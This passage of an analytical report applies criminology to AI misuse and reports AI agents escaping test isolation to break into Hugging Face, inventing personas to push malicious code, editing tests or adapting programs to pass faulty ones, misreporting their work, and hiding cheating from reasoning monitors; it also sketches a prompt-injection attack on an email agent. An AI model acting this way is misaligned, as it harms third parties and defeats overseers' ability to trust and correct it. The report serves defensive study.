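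A fraudster who switches to a downloaded model changes much less, since he keeps the same victims, story and way of collecting the money. The closest parallel in Clarke's article is probably the steering lock. England required the locks only on new cars, and thieves moved to older cars without them. When Germany required them on all cars, car theft fell at once and stayed down.

Safeguards on closed models resemble the English rule, and open-weight models are like the older cars without locks. England's problem could shrink as the old cars were scrapped, but downloaded models don't wear out, and developers keep releasing better ones. The Decoder quotes UK AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking abilities pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

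To copy the German rule, governments would have to get every capable developer to hold back. In October China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws, according to Baptista. Such a rule would be hard to apply to a general programming model that is also good at hacking.

A model that is free to download still takes work to install and money to run, and the largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has. In an invented example, an attack with a closed model costs $400 and has a 5 percent chance of success. Leaving aside the risk of capture, the attack is worthwhile against any target that would yield more than $8,000. If the provider blocks the attacker, he can switch to an open model, but the attack then costs $600 and has a 3 percent chance of success, so the target must yield more than $20,000.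 Blocking him therefore protects targets worth between $8,000 and $20,000, but not richer ones. This protection ends when an open model appears that is as good and as cheap to use as the closed one.

How many offenders switch to a downloaded model will therefore depend on the crime. Most of the people who had Grok undress strangers in photos with a one-line reply would not bother to install anything. A romance scammer might, because a small uncensored model is good enough for writing messages. A state-backed group can afford to run the largest open models, and once it does, the provider can no longer observe its attacks or warn the victims.

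The evidence from physical settings therefore applies best to impulsive users and to crimes that need the strongest model, but poorly to crimes that someone could commit with an old, small model.

### How far open models trail

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the ability measured. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability and measures the lag from the day a public closed model first reached an open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an estimate for hacking by the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder reports a broader estimate by UK AISI.

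| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days on 3 December |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Performance of open models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's figure for the lag rose from 64 to 93 days because Kimi's score stayed the same while 29 days passed. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model, so the figure is lowest on release day.

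Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which OpenAI also used to test Astra. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code through any of them, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average. The gap may have narrowed since then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Epoch's hacking estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, 12 days before the weights of K3.1 Pro came out.

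All these estimates measure the lag from the public release of a closed model. If trusted defenders get the model two months before its release, they have two months more than the estimated lag.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities.

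In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built an attack. A victim who merely loaded a web page could have lost files and saved passwords. The method worked on six recent versions of Firefox.

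If defenders find 10,000 flaws during the delay and users install fixes for 6,000, attackers can no longer exploit those 6,000, even with downloaded models. The delay has only postponed attacks on the other 4,000, and publishing the fixes may have made those attacks easier. A software company can therefore close more flaws during the same delay by delivering fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

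Banks can add checks and people can learn to recognise scams, but nothing stops fraud the way a software update fixes a security flaw. A romance scammer with an uncensored copy of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, can keep using it as long as lonely people reply to messages from strangers.

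## AI agents that break rules without a human offender

In July 2026, during tests at two organisations, AI agents attacked outsiders although nobody had told them to. By contrast, a scammer who downloads an old model has decided to commit fraud, and in the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the attacks, even though Claude did most of the work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

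Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with their refusals reduced to measure their maximum capability.

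According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They shared an improvised message board and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, cite an independent investigation that counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack.

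The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks how a model reached its answer, so they kept going. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the intrusion did not raise their scores.

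Some agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. A different agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

No person was weighing effort, risk and reward when the agents attacked, so no measure could have changed a person's mind then. OpenAI's staff had made their decisions earlier, when they chose the tasks, ran the test without the safeguards that protect customers, and resumed testing after the agents' activity caused an outage in early July. One internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people who handled the outage didn't know how significant it was.

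### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found that no harm resulted, but said it was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because avoiding it depended on people being careful.

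UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions. The institute also couldn't establish to what extent the agents believed their targets were part of a fictional test.

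### Who could have stopped the agents

In 2025, *A Criminology of Machines* asked whether theories of crime built for people would be enough to explain AI agents. Lemieux and Abouzeid, of Georgetown University, applied 11 families of theory to 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. They call the agents "deviant", meaning that the agents departed from a rule, because "criminal" would imply an intent that the two researchers don't think the systems have.

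Routine activity theory needed little adjustment, since it leaves the offender's motives aside. In the Hugging Face case, all three of the theory's protective roles failed. The handler was missing because OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning during the test. As place manager of the test environment, OpenAI had left a way out. Hugging Face was the guardian, and its security system connected the early signs of an attack but didn't rate them urgent enough to alert the staff on call.

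Other cases involved different failures. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during exercises that an outside partner had built. The place managers failed in these incidents. The partner hadn't isolated the exercise properly, and in the most serious incident a public software library let the model register and publish a harmful package. At UK AISI, the institute had deliberately weakened the handler by turning the classifiers off, but the human guardians were still effective.

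Handlers can do little to control people they don't know, but a developer knows its own model well. It can read the model's reasoning during a task, stop the task, and retrain the model afterwards. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Retraining is the closest equivalent to punishing a model, and it can go wrong. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which researchers penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this to drug dealers who respond to police pressure by changing how they sell. A developer that wants to keep its monitor useful therefore has to avoid training the model on the reasoning that the monitor checks.

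### Why precipitators fit better

Lemieux and Abouzeid say rational choice theory only partly fits AI agents. An agent does compare options and switch to easier ones, and the Hugging Face agents pursued a reward they wrongly expected to get. But the developer and the victim bear the consequences instead of the agent, so the agent's penalty in the expected-gain formula is zero.

They find that Wortley's precipitators match the record more closely than the 25 techniques do. The "GO" message was a pressure from a peer. In Anthropic's exercises, the prompt included a statement that the models had no internet access, and some models treated this as a permission, reasoning that their targets must be simulated. Tasks with no permitted solution were provocations.

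The first two examples are convincing, because a message or a false assurance can change what an agent does without the agent weighing the consequences. The third is weaker, because Wortley's provocations work through stress and anger. Lemieux and Abouzeid reject another theory, general strain theory, because nobody can show that an agent has such feelings. An impossible task may simply leave an agent with no permitted way to finish.

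Cornish and Clarke objected to Wortley that people bring long-standing needs into each setting. An agent brings less, since a prompt supplies its goal, but it still brings tendencies from its training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run behind the main model, and that the training rewarded them.

Precipitators describe what led the agents to break rules, but the 25 techniques still help developers choose and organise remedies. Lemieux and Abouzeid group their remedies under the techniques' usual headings: isolation increases effort, monitoring increases risk, and clear statements of what an agent may attack remove excuses.

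This evidence comes from incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish. The collection has no comparable cases in which an agent met the same conditions and behaved well, and only UK AISI's report counts the runs that went right. The collection therefore can't show how common such behaviour is or which condition caused it. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of its four incidents. The company also changed its explanation. In July it mostly blamed the test set-up, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

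### The auditor notice

Experiments can separate conditions that occur together in real incidents. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Murat Ozer and Isaac Kofi Nti of the University of Cincinnati gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A program to recognise palindromes, for example, had to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

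The agent was told to follow the specification and not to change the tests, and that its work would be accepted only if every test passed. One test was faulty, so an honest agent had to leave it failing. Ozer and Nti counted it as cheating if an agent edited the tests or adapted its program to pass the faulty one.

Each model did every task under three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown), both with and without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. This made 600 episodes in total. The design and analysis were registered in advance.

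The notice had no confirmed overall effect. The odds of cheating with it were 0.60 times the odds without it, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.35 to 1.02, which includes no effect. Pressure had no confirmed effect either after Ozer and Nti corrected for testing several hypotheses. They later added two models and a new instruction, so the last two rows and the last column of the table are exploratory. The comparisons within each model are also exploratory.

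| Model | Cheated, no notice | Cheated, auditor notice | Cheated, priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |

The notice reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but made no real difference to the other models. With the notice, Qwen considered getting caught in 62 percent of its cheating episodes, up from 17 percent, but it cheated just as often. One Qwen agent reasoned that an auditor would understand why it had fixed a faulty test.

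The models' answers to questions about cheating did not predict their behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86 percent of its registered episodes. Users could not rely on the agents' own reports either. In 97 percent of all cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but agents explained it clearly in only 30 percent of the reports.

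Other experiments make the effect of a notice look even less predictable. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a different set of impossible programming tasks, and the model cheated on 22 of 60. Announcing an AI reviewer cut this to 8, and announcing either a human reviewer or just a recording cut it to 6. A plain rule against that form of cheating cut it to 1. Ghosh couldn't tell whether the notices worked by suggesting detection or by reminding the model what was expected.

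In contrast, *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* found only weak effects from telling seven open-weight models that they were under evaluation, and no consistent effect from telling them that someone might check their records. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents in 420 teams and told them not to discuss their tasks. Telling the agents that an auditor read the team chat doubled the forbidden discussion, perhaps because it drew their attention to the chat.

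### When a fine is a price

Some models respond to a stated penalty even though they won't pay it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), 12 models chose a supplier for a company. The law required a certified supplier, and the cheapest one cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified supplier. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the law in every trial when the prompt didn't mention a fine, in only 34 percent of trials when it said a $2,400 fine was possible but unlikely, and in 100 percent when the fine was large and likely.

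This is what the expected-gain formula predicts if the model calculates on the company's behalf. A $2,400 fine that will probably never be imposed costs the company less, on average, than $2,400 in higher prices. Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, obeyed every time, whether or not the prompt mentioned the small fine. So some agents weigh a penalty by how it affects whoever they are working for, and a weak penalty may lead them to break the rule more often than no penalty would.

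Punishing the agent itself looks less promising. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and continued as before. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict.

### Did one instruction remove an excuse?

Ozer and Nti describe their priority instruction as one sentence, but it told the agent that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, that the agent should leave that test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this instruction. The five models that had cheated without it had done so in 88 percent of the matching episodes.

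The new instruction arguably counts as "remove excuses", because it ruled out two arguments the agents had used. The agents had often justified themselves much as human offenders do. A DeepSeek agent called the tests "the source of truth", and others decided that the specification must be wrong.

The original instructions were unclear because they named a goal and a method that conflicted. A human programmer might also have asked which one mattered more. An excuse in Clarke and Homel's sense protects someone from guilt, and nothing in the experiment shows that the agents felt any. For most of the episodes, the clarification of the instructions explains the result without assuming that the agents felt guilt.

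It doesn't explain the 27 episodes in which Qwen or DeepSeek edited the tests, because the instructions had plainly forbidden such edits. The new instruction kept the ban, yet the edits stopped. Permission to leave the test failing probably mattered, since it gave the agent an honest way to finish. That is closer to "assist compliance". *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* supports this reading. When the safe tool for a task failed permanently, models used a forbidden one more often in 18 of 21 comparisons, whereas a temporary wait made no consistent difference.

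An experiment could settle the matter by testing the priority rule and the permission to stop separately. Until then, a clear instruction is easy enough to add that it is worth using anyway. However, its perfect score comes from tasks whose author knew exactly which conflict would arise, and few customers can list every conflict an agent will meet in a day's work.

### Measures that don't depend on fear

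When an agent breaks rules on its own, the customer using it may be honest and unaware of what it did. This differs from deliberate misuse, where the provider is dealing with a person who may give up, lie or come back under another name. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents that were given ordinary requests for public data and began looking for security flaws in the websites when the normal download failed. If a customer's agent did this, an identity check would confirm that the customer was respectable, and a ban would penalize someone who had only asked for statistics.

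The table covers this second situation, an agent that goes too far while working for an honest customer.

| Measure at the API | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Limit its tools, network access and passwords | Removes the means, if the provider runs the tools |
| Run classifiers on its answers | Blocks a harmful step, whatever led to it |
| Monitor the run and pause it | Interrupts the agent before it does more damage |
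| Cap the length of the run | Leaves less time to look for a forbidden route |
| State the limits and allow it to stop | Often effective, but it can't force the agent to obey |
| Announce the monitoring | Varies by model |
| Verify the customer's identity | None, though it gives the provider someone to call |
| Ban the account | Stops the run but deters nothing |

The first four don't depend on what the agent expects or cares about, because they limit what it can do. Classifiers need some adjustment for agents, since the customer's request may be harmless and only the agent's later steps harmful.

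Effort affects agents differently than people. A burglar gets tired or nervous, but the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents kept trying for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Using many agents also makes a breach more likely. If a barrier had a 99.9 percent chance of holding against each of 1,200 independent agents, there would still be a 70 percent chance that at least one got through, and if the agents shared a message board, one success would be enough for all of them. OpenAI had tested its barrier, but the agents still found previously unknown flaws in it. Providers therefore need a person or an automated system to watch for barrier failures.

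OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is impossible.

In a test that OpenAI built after the intrusion, its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The comparison doesn't show which part of the instructions or software caused the drop. API customers usually write their own instructions and software, so they don't get this protection unless the provider builds it into the service.

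## Where influencing an offender works and where it fails

A limit on an agent's tools works whether or not the agent cares about getting caught, and the same is true of limits on people. In the 2025 and 2026 cases, AI providers seem to have prevented more misuse by restricting what offenders could do than by discouraging them.

| Case | Who acts | Where they collect the reward | What the provider can see | Substitutes | Group that did most |
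|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced cyber tools | Approved professionals, and anyone posing as one | Other people's systems | Identity and requests, but not whether the work is authorised | Other hosted models; open-weight models | Effort |
| Espionage with Claude | State-backed operators | Victims' networks | Most of the attack, in fragments | Other models; skilled staff | Risk, by interrupting the attack |
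| Storm-2139 | Sellers and buyers of stolen access | Sellers: from buyers; buyers: at the API | Traffic under stolen keys | Other keys and services | Rewards |
| Distillation | Rival developers | At the API | Questions and answers, but not the real customer | Other companies' models; their own research | Rewards, at least in experiments |
| Undressed images on X | Mostly ordinary users | The public thread | Request, photo and result | Other image tools | Effort |
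| Fraud | Fraudsters | Victims' bank accounts | Requests to the hosted model | Small downloaded models | Effort, against casual offenders |
| Threats of violence | People planning an attack | Away from any computer | What the user writes | They need no model | Risk, by alerting the police |
| Rule-breaking agents | AI agents | A test score or a finished task | Every step, if someone monitors it | Another route to the same goal | Effort, with clear instructions |

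The last column is a judgement, because companies usually changed several things at once and rarely published a comparison. Effort appears most often, mainly as refusals and blocks, which work even on people who don't fear the consequences. Risk appears twice, but in neither case because an offender was scared off. The best evidence for persuasion comes from outside the AI companies, in the trials of website warnings and the police adverts about booters. Those measures reached people who hadn't yet decided whether to offend.

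A provider's influence over an offender depends largely on how much the offender needs the model. A company training its own model to imitate Claude needs Claude's answers, so it has to keep querying Claude, and Anthropic can monitor it and degrade the data it collects. A man planning to shoot someone doesn't need a model, so a refusal does little to stop him. In general, the more of the work a model does, the more the provider sees and the harder the model is to replace. Fraud is an exception, because a scammer may use a model all day and still manage with a small free one.

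### When one success is too many

In all these cases, stopping most of the misuse is valuable even if some gets through, but that changes when a single successful attempt could kill thousands of people.

In a hypothetical example, people make 1,000 attempts a year at a crime with a model's help, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. A safeguard that stops 95 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded lowers each attempt's chance to 0.05 percent and the expected number of successes from 10 a year to 0.5.

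If the crime is a $10,000 fraud, expected losses fall from $100,000 to $5,000, which is a large gain. If it is an attack with a mass-casualty weapon, the figure that matters is the chance of at least one success:

**1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39**

Each attempt has a 99.95 percent chance of failing, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is about 61 percent. That leaves a 39 percent chance of a catastrophe in a single year, and over ten years a catastrophe is almost certain. To cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, the safeguard would have to stop 99.9 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 20 would have the same effect with the original safeguard.

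The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose the safeguard stops every attempt in 19 years out of 20 and fails completely in the other, because someone publishes a jailbreak that everybody uses. The average is still 0.5 successes a year, but the chance of at least one in any given year is only 5 percent, and the bad year has about ten successes. Testing the safeguard in a good year would not reveal this weakness.

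Attempts also differ in their chance of success. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 come from experts who succeed half the time, and the other 990 from novices who succeed once in 200 tries. The expected total is still about 10 successes, about half of them by experts. A safeguard that stopped every novice and no expert would leave the chance of at least one success at 99.9 percent. A provider therefore needs to know how its safeguard performs against the most capable people, and an average over all testers won't show that.

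Providers, like attackers, learn from each failure. Reacting quickly helps providers more if attempts come in bursts. Insurgent attacks in Iraq followed this pattern, according to Shane Johnson and Alex Braithwaite in Freilich and Newman's collection *Reducing Terrorism through Situational Crime Prevention*. After one attack, others nearby were more likely for a short time. If misuse spreads in the same way, a fix on the first day prevents far more of it than the same fix a month later, though it doesn't prevent the first successful attempt.

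### Can situational methods work on terrorists?

Situational crime prevention works by changing the effort, risk and reward of a crime, which makes it least promising against the people most likely to attempt mass murder. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists*, Clarke and Newman (2006) argued that it still applies to them. They wanted governments to rely less on hunting terrorists down and more on protecting targets, controlling tools and weapons, and removing everyday conditions that make attacks possible.

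In *Policing Terrorism*, a later manual for American police chiefs, Newman and Clarke warn against confusing motivation with commitment. However strongly a suicide bomber believes in the cause, he still needs explosives, a target and a way to reach it, and the police can interfere with each. Practical considerations can also override ideology. According to the manual, Osama bin Laden wanted the hijackers of 11 September 2001 to attack the White House, but they didn't, because it was too small a target.

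Their main statistical evidence is about aircraft. Hijackings in the United States fell from an average of 27 a year in 1971–72 to 9.4 a year in 1973–85, and those elsewhere fell from 33 to 22.7. Bombings of aircraft fell too, so hijackers don't seem to have switched to bombs. But airport screening began at about the same time as an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return hijackers, so the agreement may explain part of the fall. Many hijackers of that period were flying between the two countries, and stopping them was a different problem from stopping people who intended to die.

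Newman and Clarke are more worried about adaptation, in which attackers keep the same goal and find a way around the new defence. After a truck bomb failed to bring down the World Trade Center in 1993, the next attackers used airliners.

Critics think this account leaves out too much. Fussey and Richards (2008), in *Researching and understanding terrorism*, object that Clarke and Newman dismissed the differences between crime and terrorism as "of marginal importance". They cite a study of Northern Ireland in which 85 percent of non-political murders happened in the home, compared with 6 percent of political ones. This is weak evidence against situational prevention, which already treats crimes in different settings as different problems. Their point about resilience is stronger, because a terrorist group may plan for years and survive failures that would make a burglar give up. Fussey (2011),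 in *An economy of choice*, adds that ideology and motivation help shape operational choices, which makes those choices hard to study in isolation.

Later research partly supports both sides. *Situational crime prevention and terrorism*, a review of studies from 2006 to 2016, found much support for the approach but also weaknesses in the data and methods. CREST's *Terrorist decision making*, based on more than 80 terrorist autobiographies, found that terrorists of many kinds weigh security and risk continuously and rationally, although those who survived to write memoirs were probably more careful than most. By contrast, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) observed that the September 11 hijackers seemed largely indifferent to the personal gains and losses that criminologists usually measure.

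These findings are compatible. A terrorist may try hard to avoid being caught before an attack but not care what happens to him afterwards. Monitoring can therefore still interrupt him, even if the threat of a ban wouldn't deter him.

Better defences can also change which attacks remain. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found that stronger security in the United States after September 11 did not push attacks onto American targets abroad. But the same researchers reported in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020) that the share of attacks on those targets that killed someone rose from 23 to about 64 percent. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41. The share also rises when nonfatal attacks become rarer, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean more deaths, but it does make a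 count of attacks a poor measure of safety.

Even when most terrorist plots fail, the few that succeed can kill many people. Schmid (2012), in *Terrorism Prevention as Situational Crime Prevention*, counted 88 serious jihadist plots to cause mass casualties in Europe. All but two failed or were stopped, but those two, in Madrid and London, killed more than 200 people. Schmid attributes some of the failures to the terrorists' ineptitude. A capable model could remove that protection by correcting their mistakes.

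Attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons have been rare, which is the main reason to doubt that 1,000 attempts a year is realistic. Newman and Clarke explain that these weapons are hard to get, complicated to use and unpredictable, and may kill the attackers' own sympathisers. Even shoulder-fired missiles, which are easier to buy, had apparently never been used against an American airliner when they wrote. In the Freilich and Newman volume, William Clark says that bioterrorism has no verified deaths, although anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001.

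AI could weaken some of these obstacles, particularly the complexity, but it won't stop a virus from infecting an attacker's friends. A provider that keeps its model from teaching the hardest steps preserves an existing obstacle. This should work as well on a fanatic as on anyone else, if he can't learn those steps elsewhere.

### Four numbers behind a cyber risk

The invented example combined everyone's attempts into one figure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk down further. Their method amounts to this formula:

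**yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

They built nine models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, and broke down the chance of success by the attack steps in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For each model, they estimated the risk with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how the four quantities would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

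Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one of the models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. A computer then repeatedly sampled the estimates at random to produce a range of possible outcomes.

In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of the time increased the estimated risk. The estimate rose further for an AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the models, so AI seemed to help with both the number of attacks and their quality. Neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more.

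The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. The simulated experts usually predicted less risk and were more confident in their answers, which is a reason to use them cautiously. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Models have also improved a great deal since December 2025, so the estimates for an AI that completes every task may now be more relevant.

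The breakdown is still useful to a provider, because different safeguards act on different quantities. In an invented example, 200 fraudsters each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of taking $10,000, so expected losses are $100,000 a year. Identity checks deter a quarter of the fraudsters, bans halve the attempts made by the rest, and refusals halve the chance of success. Together these measures cut expected losses by 81 percent, to $18,750, though none would cut them by more than half on its own.

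The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the least capable fraudsters are likely to give up first. Multiplying the four quantities can also give the same expected damage for frequent small losses and a rare catastrophe. For example, a hundred frauds of $10,000 each and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion disaster both come to $1 million. To tell them apart, a provider needs the whole range of outcomes, which the simulations supply. It also needs a good estimate of the number of attempts. In the mass-casualty example, the chance of catastrophe was 39 percent or 1 percent depending on that number, which in turn depends on two of the quantities the experts disagreed about most.

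### When the account holder is the victim

Every measure aimed at a customer assumes the customer is the one misbehaving. But someone else may have stolen the customer's API key, or hijacked the customer's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent will read.

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to sort its email. An attacker sends a message with white text on a white background, telling the agent to forward customers' passport scans to an outside address. The provider sees a respectable company's agent reading email and sending attachments, which is the agent's job.

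The attacker has no account with the provider, so he has shown no ID, has accepted no rules and has nothing there to lose. An identity check gives the provider the victim's name. A ban stops this theft but also shuts down the travel company's email, and the attacker can send the same message to its competitors. Strict identity checks may even encourage hijacking, because they make a verified account more valuable to someone who couldn't pass them.

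Limits on the agent work better. The travel company could let the agent read messages from strangers but require a person's approval before it sends files to a new address. The provider can run a classifier on the material the agent reads, as well as on the customer's own requests. It can also alert the company, which knows at once that it has no reason to send passport scans to a stranger, when the provider can only guess. The company then becomes a guardian in the sense of routine activity theory.

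A provider that notices suspicious activity often can't tell whether the account holder is an offender or a victim. Pausing the account, replacing its keys and asking the owner to log in again stops the damage in both cases, and disrupts an honest owner's business for hours rather than destroying it. If the misuse resumes, the owner becomes a likelier suspect, though their AI agent may have reopened the email that hijacked it. Contacting the owner also warns them if they are guilty. If the misuse might involve a mass-casualty weapon, the provider therefore has good reason to alert the authorities first.

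### Eleven principles for a determined offender

In *Developing an alternative formulation of SCP principles*, Ekblom and Hirschfield (2014) looked for a classification better suited to committed offenders. A British government body that protects national infrastructure had funded them to help security managers deal with "hostile reconnaissance", in which terrorists, robbers or spies scout a site before attacking it. They tried to fill in the table of 25 techniques with suitable measures but made little progress.

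Some of the techniques, such as making rules easier to follow, seemed pointless against highly motivated people. Ekblom and Hirschfield also worried that effort, risk and reward were "interchangeable currency". If a site becomes harder to enter, someone who wants the reward badly enough may take a bigger risk instead. They concluded that managers should consider the three together.

Their alternative has 11 principles, each beginning with D, that describe how a measure affects the offender at the scene. They wrote about physical sites, so the API examples below are this report's own, as are the judgements in the last column.

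| Principle | Effect on the offender | Example at an API | Depends on his state of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat | Blocks his access or information | A classifier stops a dangerous answer | No |
| Disable or deny | Makes his equipment useless or unavailable | An agent has no internet access | No |
| Direct or deflect | Steers him towards or away from something | A risky request goes to a weaker model | Sometimes |
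| Deter, known | He knows the risk and finds it too high | The provider says it reports certain crimes | Yes |
| Deter, unknown | He can't tell what controls he faces | The provider announces monitoring without details | Yes |
| Discourage | The effort looks too great or the reward too small | Advanced access requires a long application | Yes |
| Demotivate | Awakens feelings that oppose the crime | A warning describes the harm to the person in a photo | Yes |
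| Deceive | He acts on false information | A suspected copier gets answers that train a model badly | Yes |
| Disconcert | Startles him into giving himself away | An identity check appears without warning | Yes |
| Detect | Exposes him | Investigators connect activity across accounts | No |
| Detain | Holds him, or records enough to trace him | The provider preserves evidence for the police | No |

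"Disconcert" came from the security manager of a London concert venue, whose staff moved metal-detecting arches around at random. People carrying knives who turned a corner and met an arch often flinched, threw the weapon away or turned back.

Ekblom and Hirschfield sort the 11 principles into three overlapping modes. Practical measures limit what offenders can do, psychological ones change how they see, think or feel, and personal ones spot, catch or trace them. These modes separate effects that the 25 techniques combine. Among the techniques, an identity check comes under "reduce anonymity" whether it scares an applicant away or helps the police find him later. Under the principles, the first effect is deterrence and the second belongs under "detain".

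This makes the scheme better for planning against people who can't be frightened. A provider facing a state-backed group could expect little from "deter" and "demotivate" and put its effort into "defeat", "disable" and "detect". The same three work on an AI agent that breaks rules with no human offender behind it, but it is unclear what "disconcert" would mean for software. "Deceive" might waste a would-be bomb-maker's time, but a false answer about a dangerous chemical could injure an honest chemist.

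The scheme is less useful when an account has been hijacked, because its principles describe effects on the perpetrator. A provider could follow "detect" and "detain" carefully and still act against the travel company that owns the account. Renaming a safeguard also doesn't make it more likely to stop all 1,000 attempts.

Neither classification has a separate category for limiting the damage once an attack succeeds. Schmid describes a broader model of terrorism prevention by the researcher Tore Bjørgo, in which reducing harmful consequences is one of nine elements. That could mean keeping backups in case of a cyberattack or stockpiling treatments in case of a biological attack. Governments, hospitals and businesses would have to do most of this work, since an AI provider controls little of what happens after an attack.

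Ekblom and Hirschfield tried out their toolkit at sites including a London office block, a Yorkshire railway station and a Manchester chemical plant. Security managers liked it, and some wanted to use it to train staff. Formal testing was still under way when they published. They wrote that only an evaluation could show whether managers using such an approach came up with more and better security measures.
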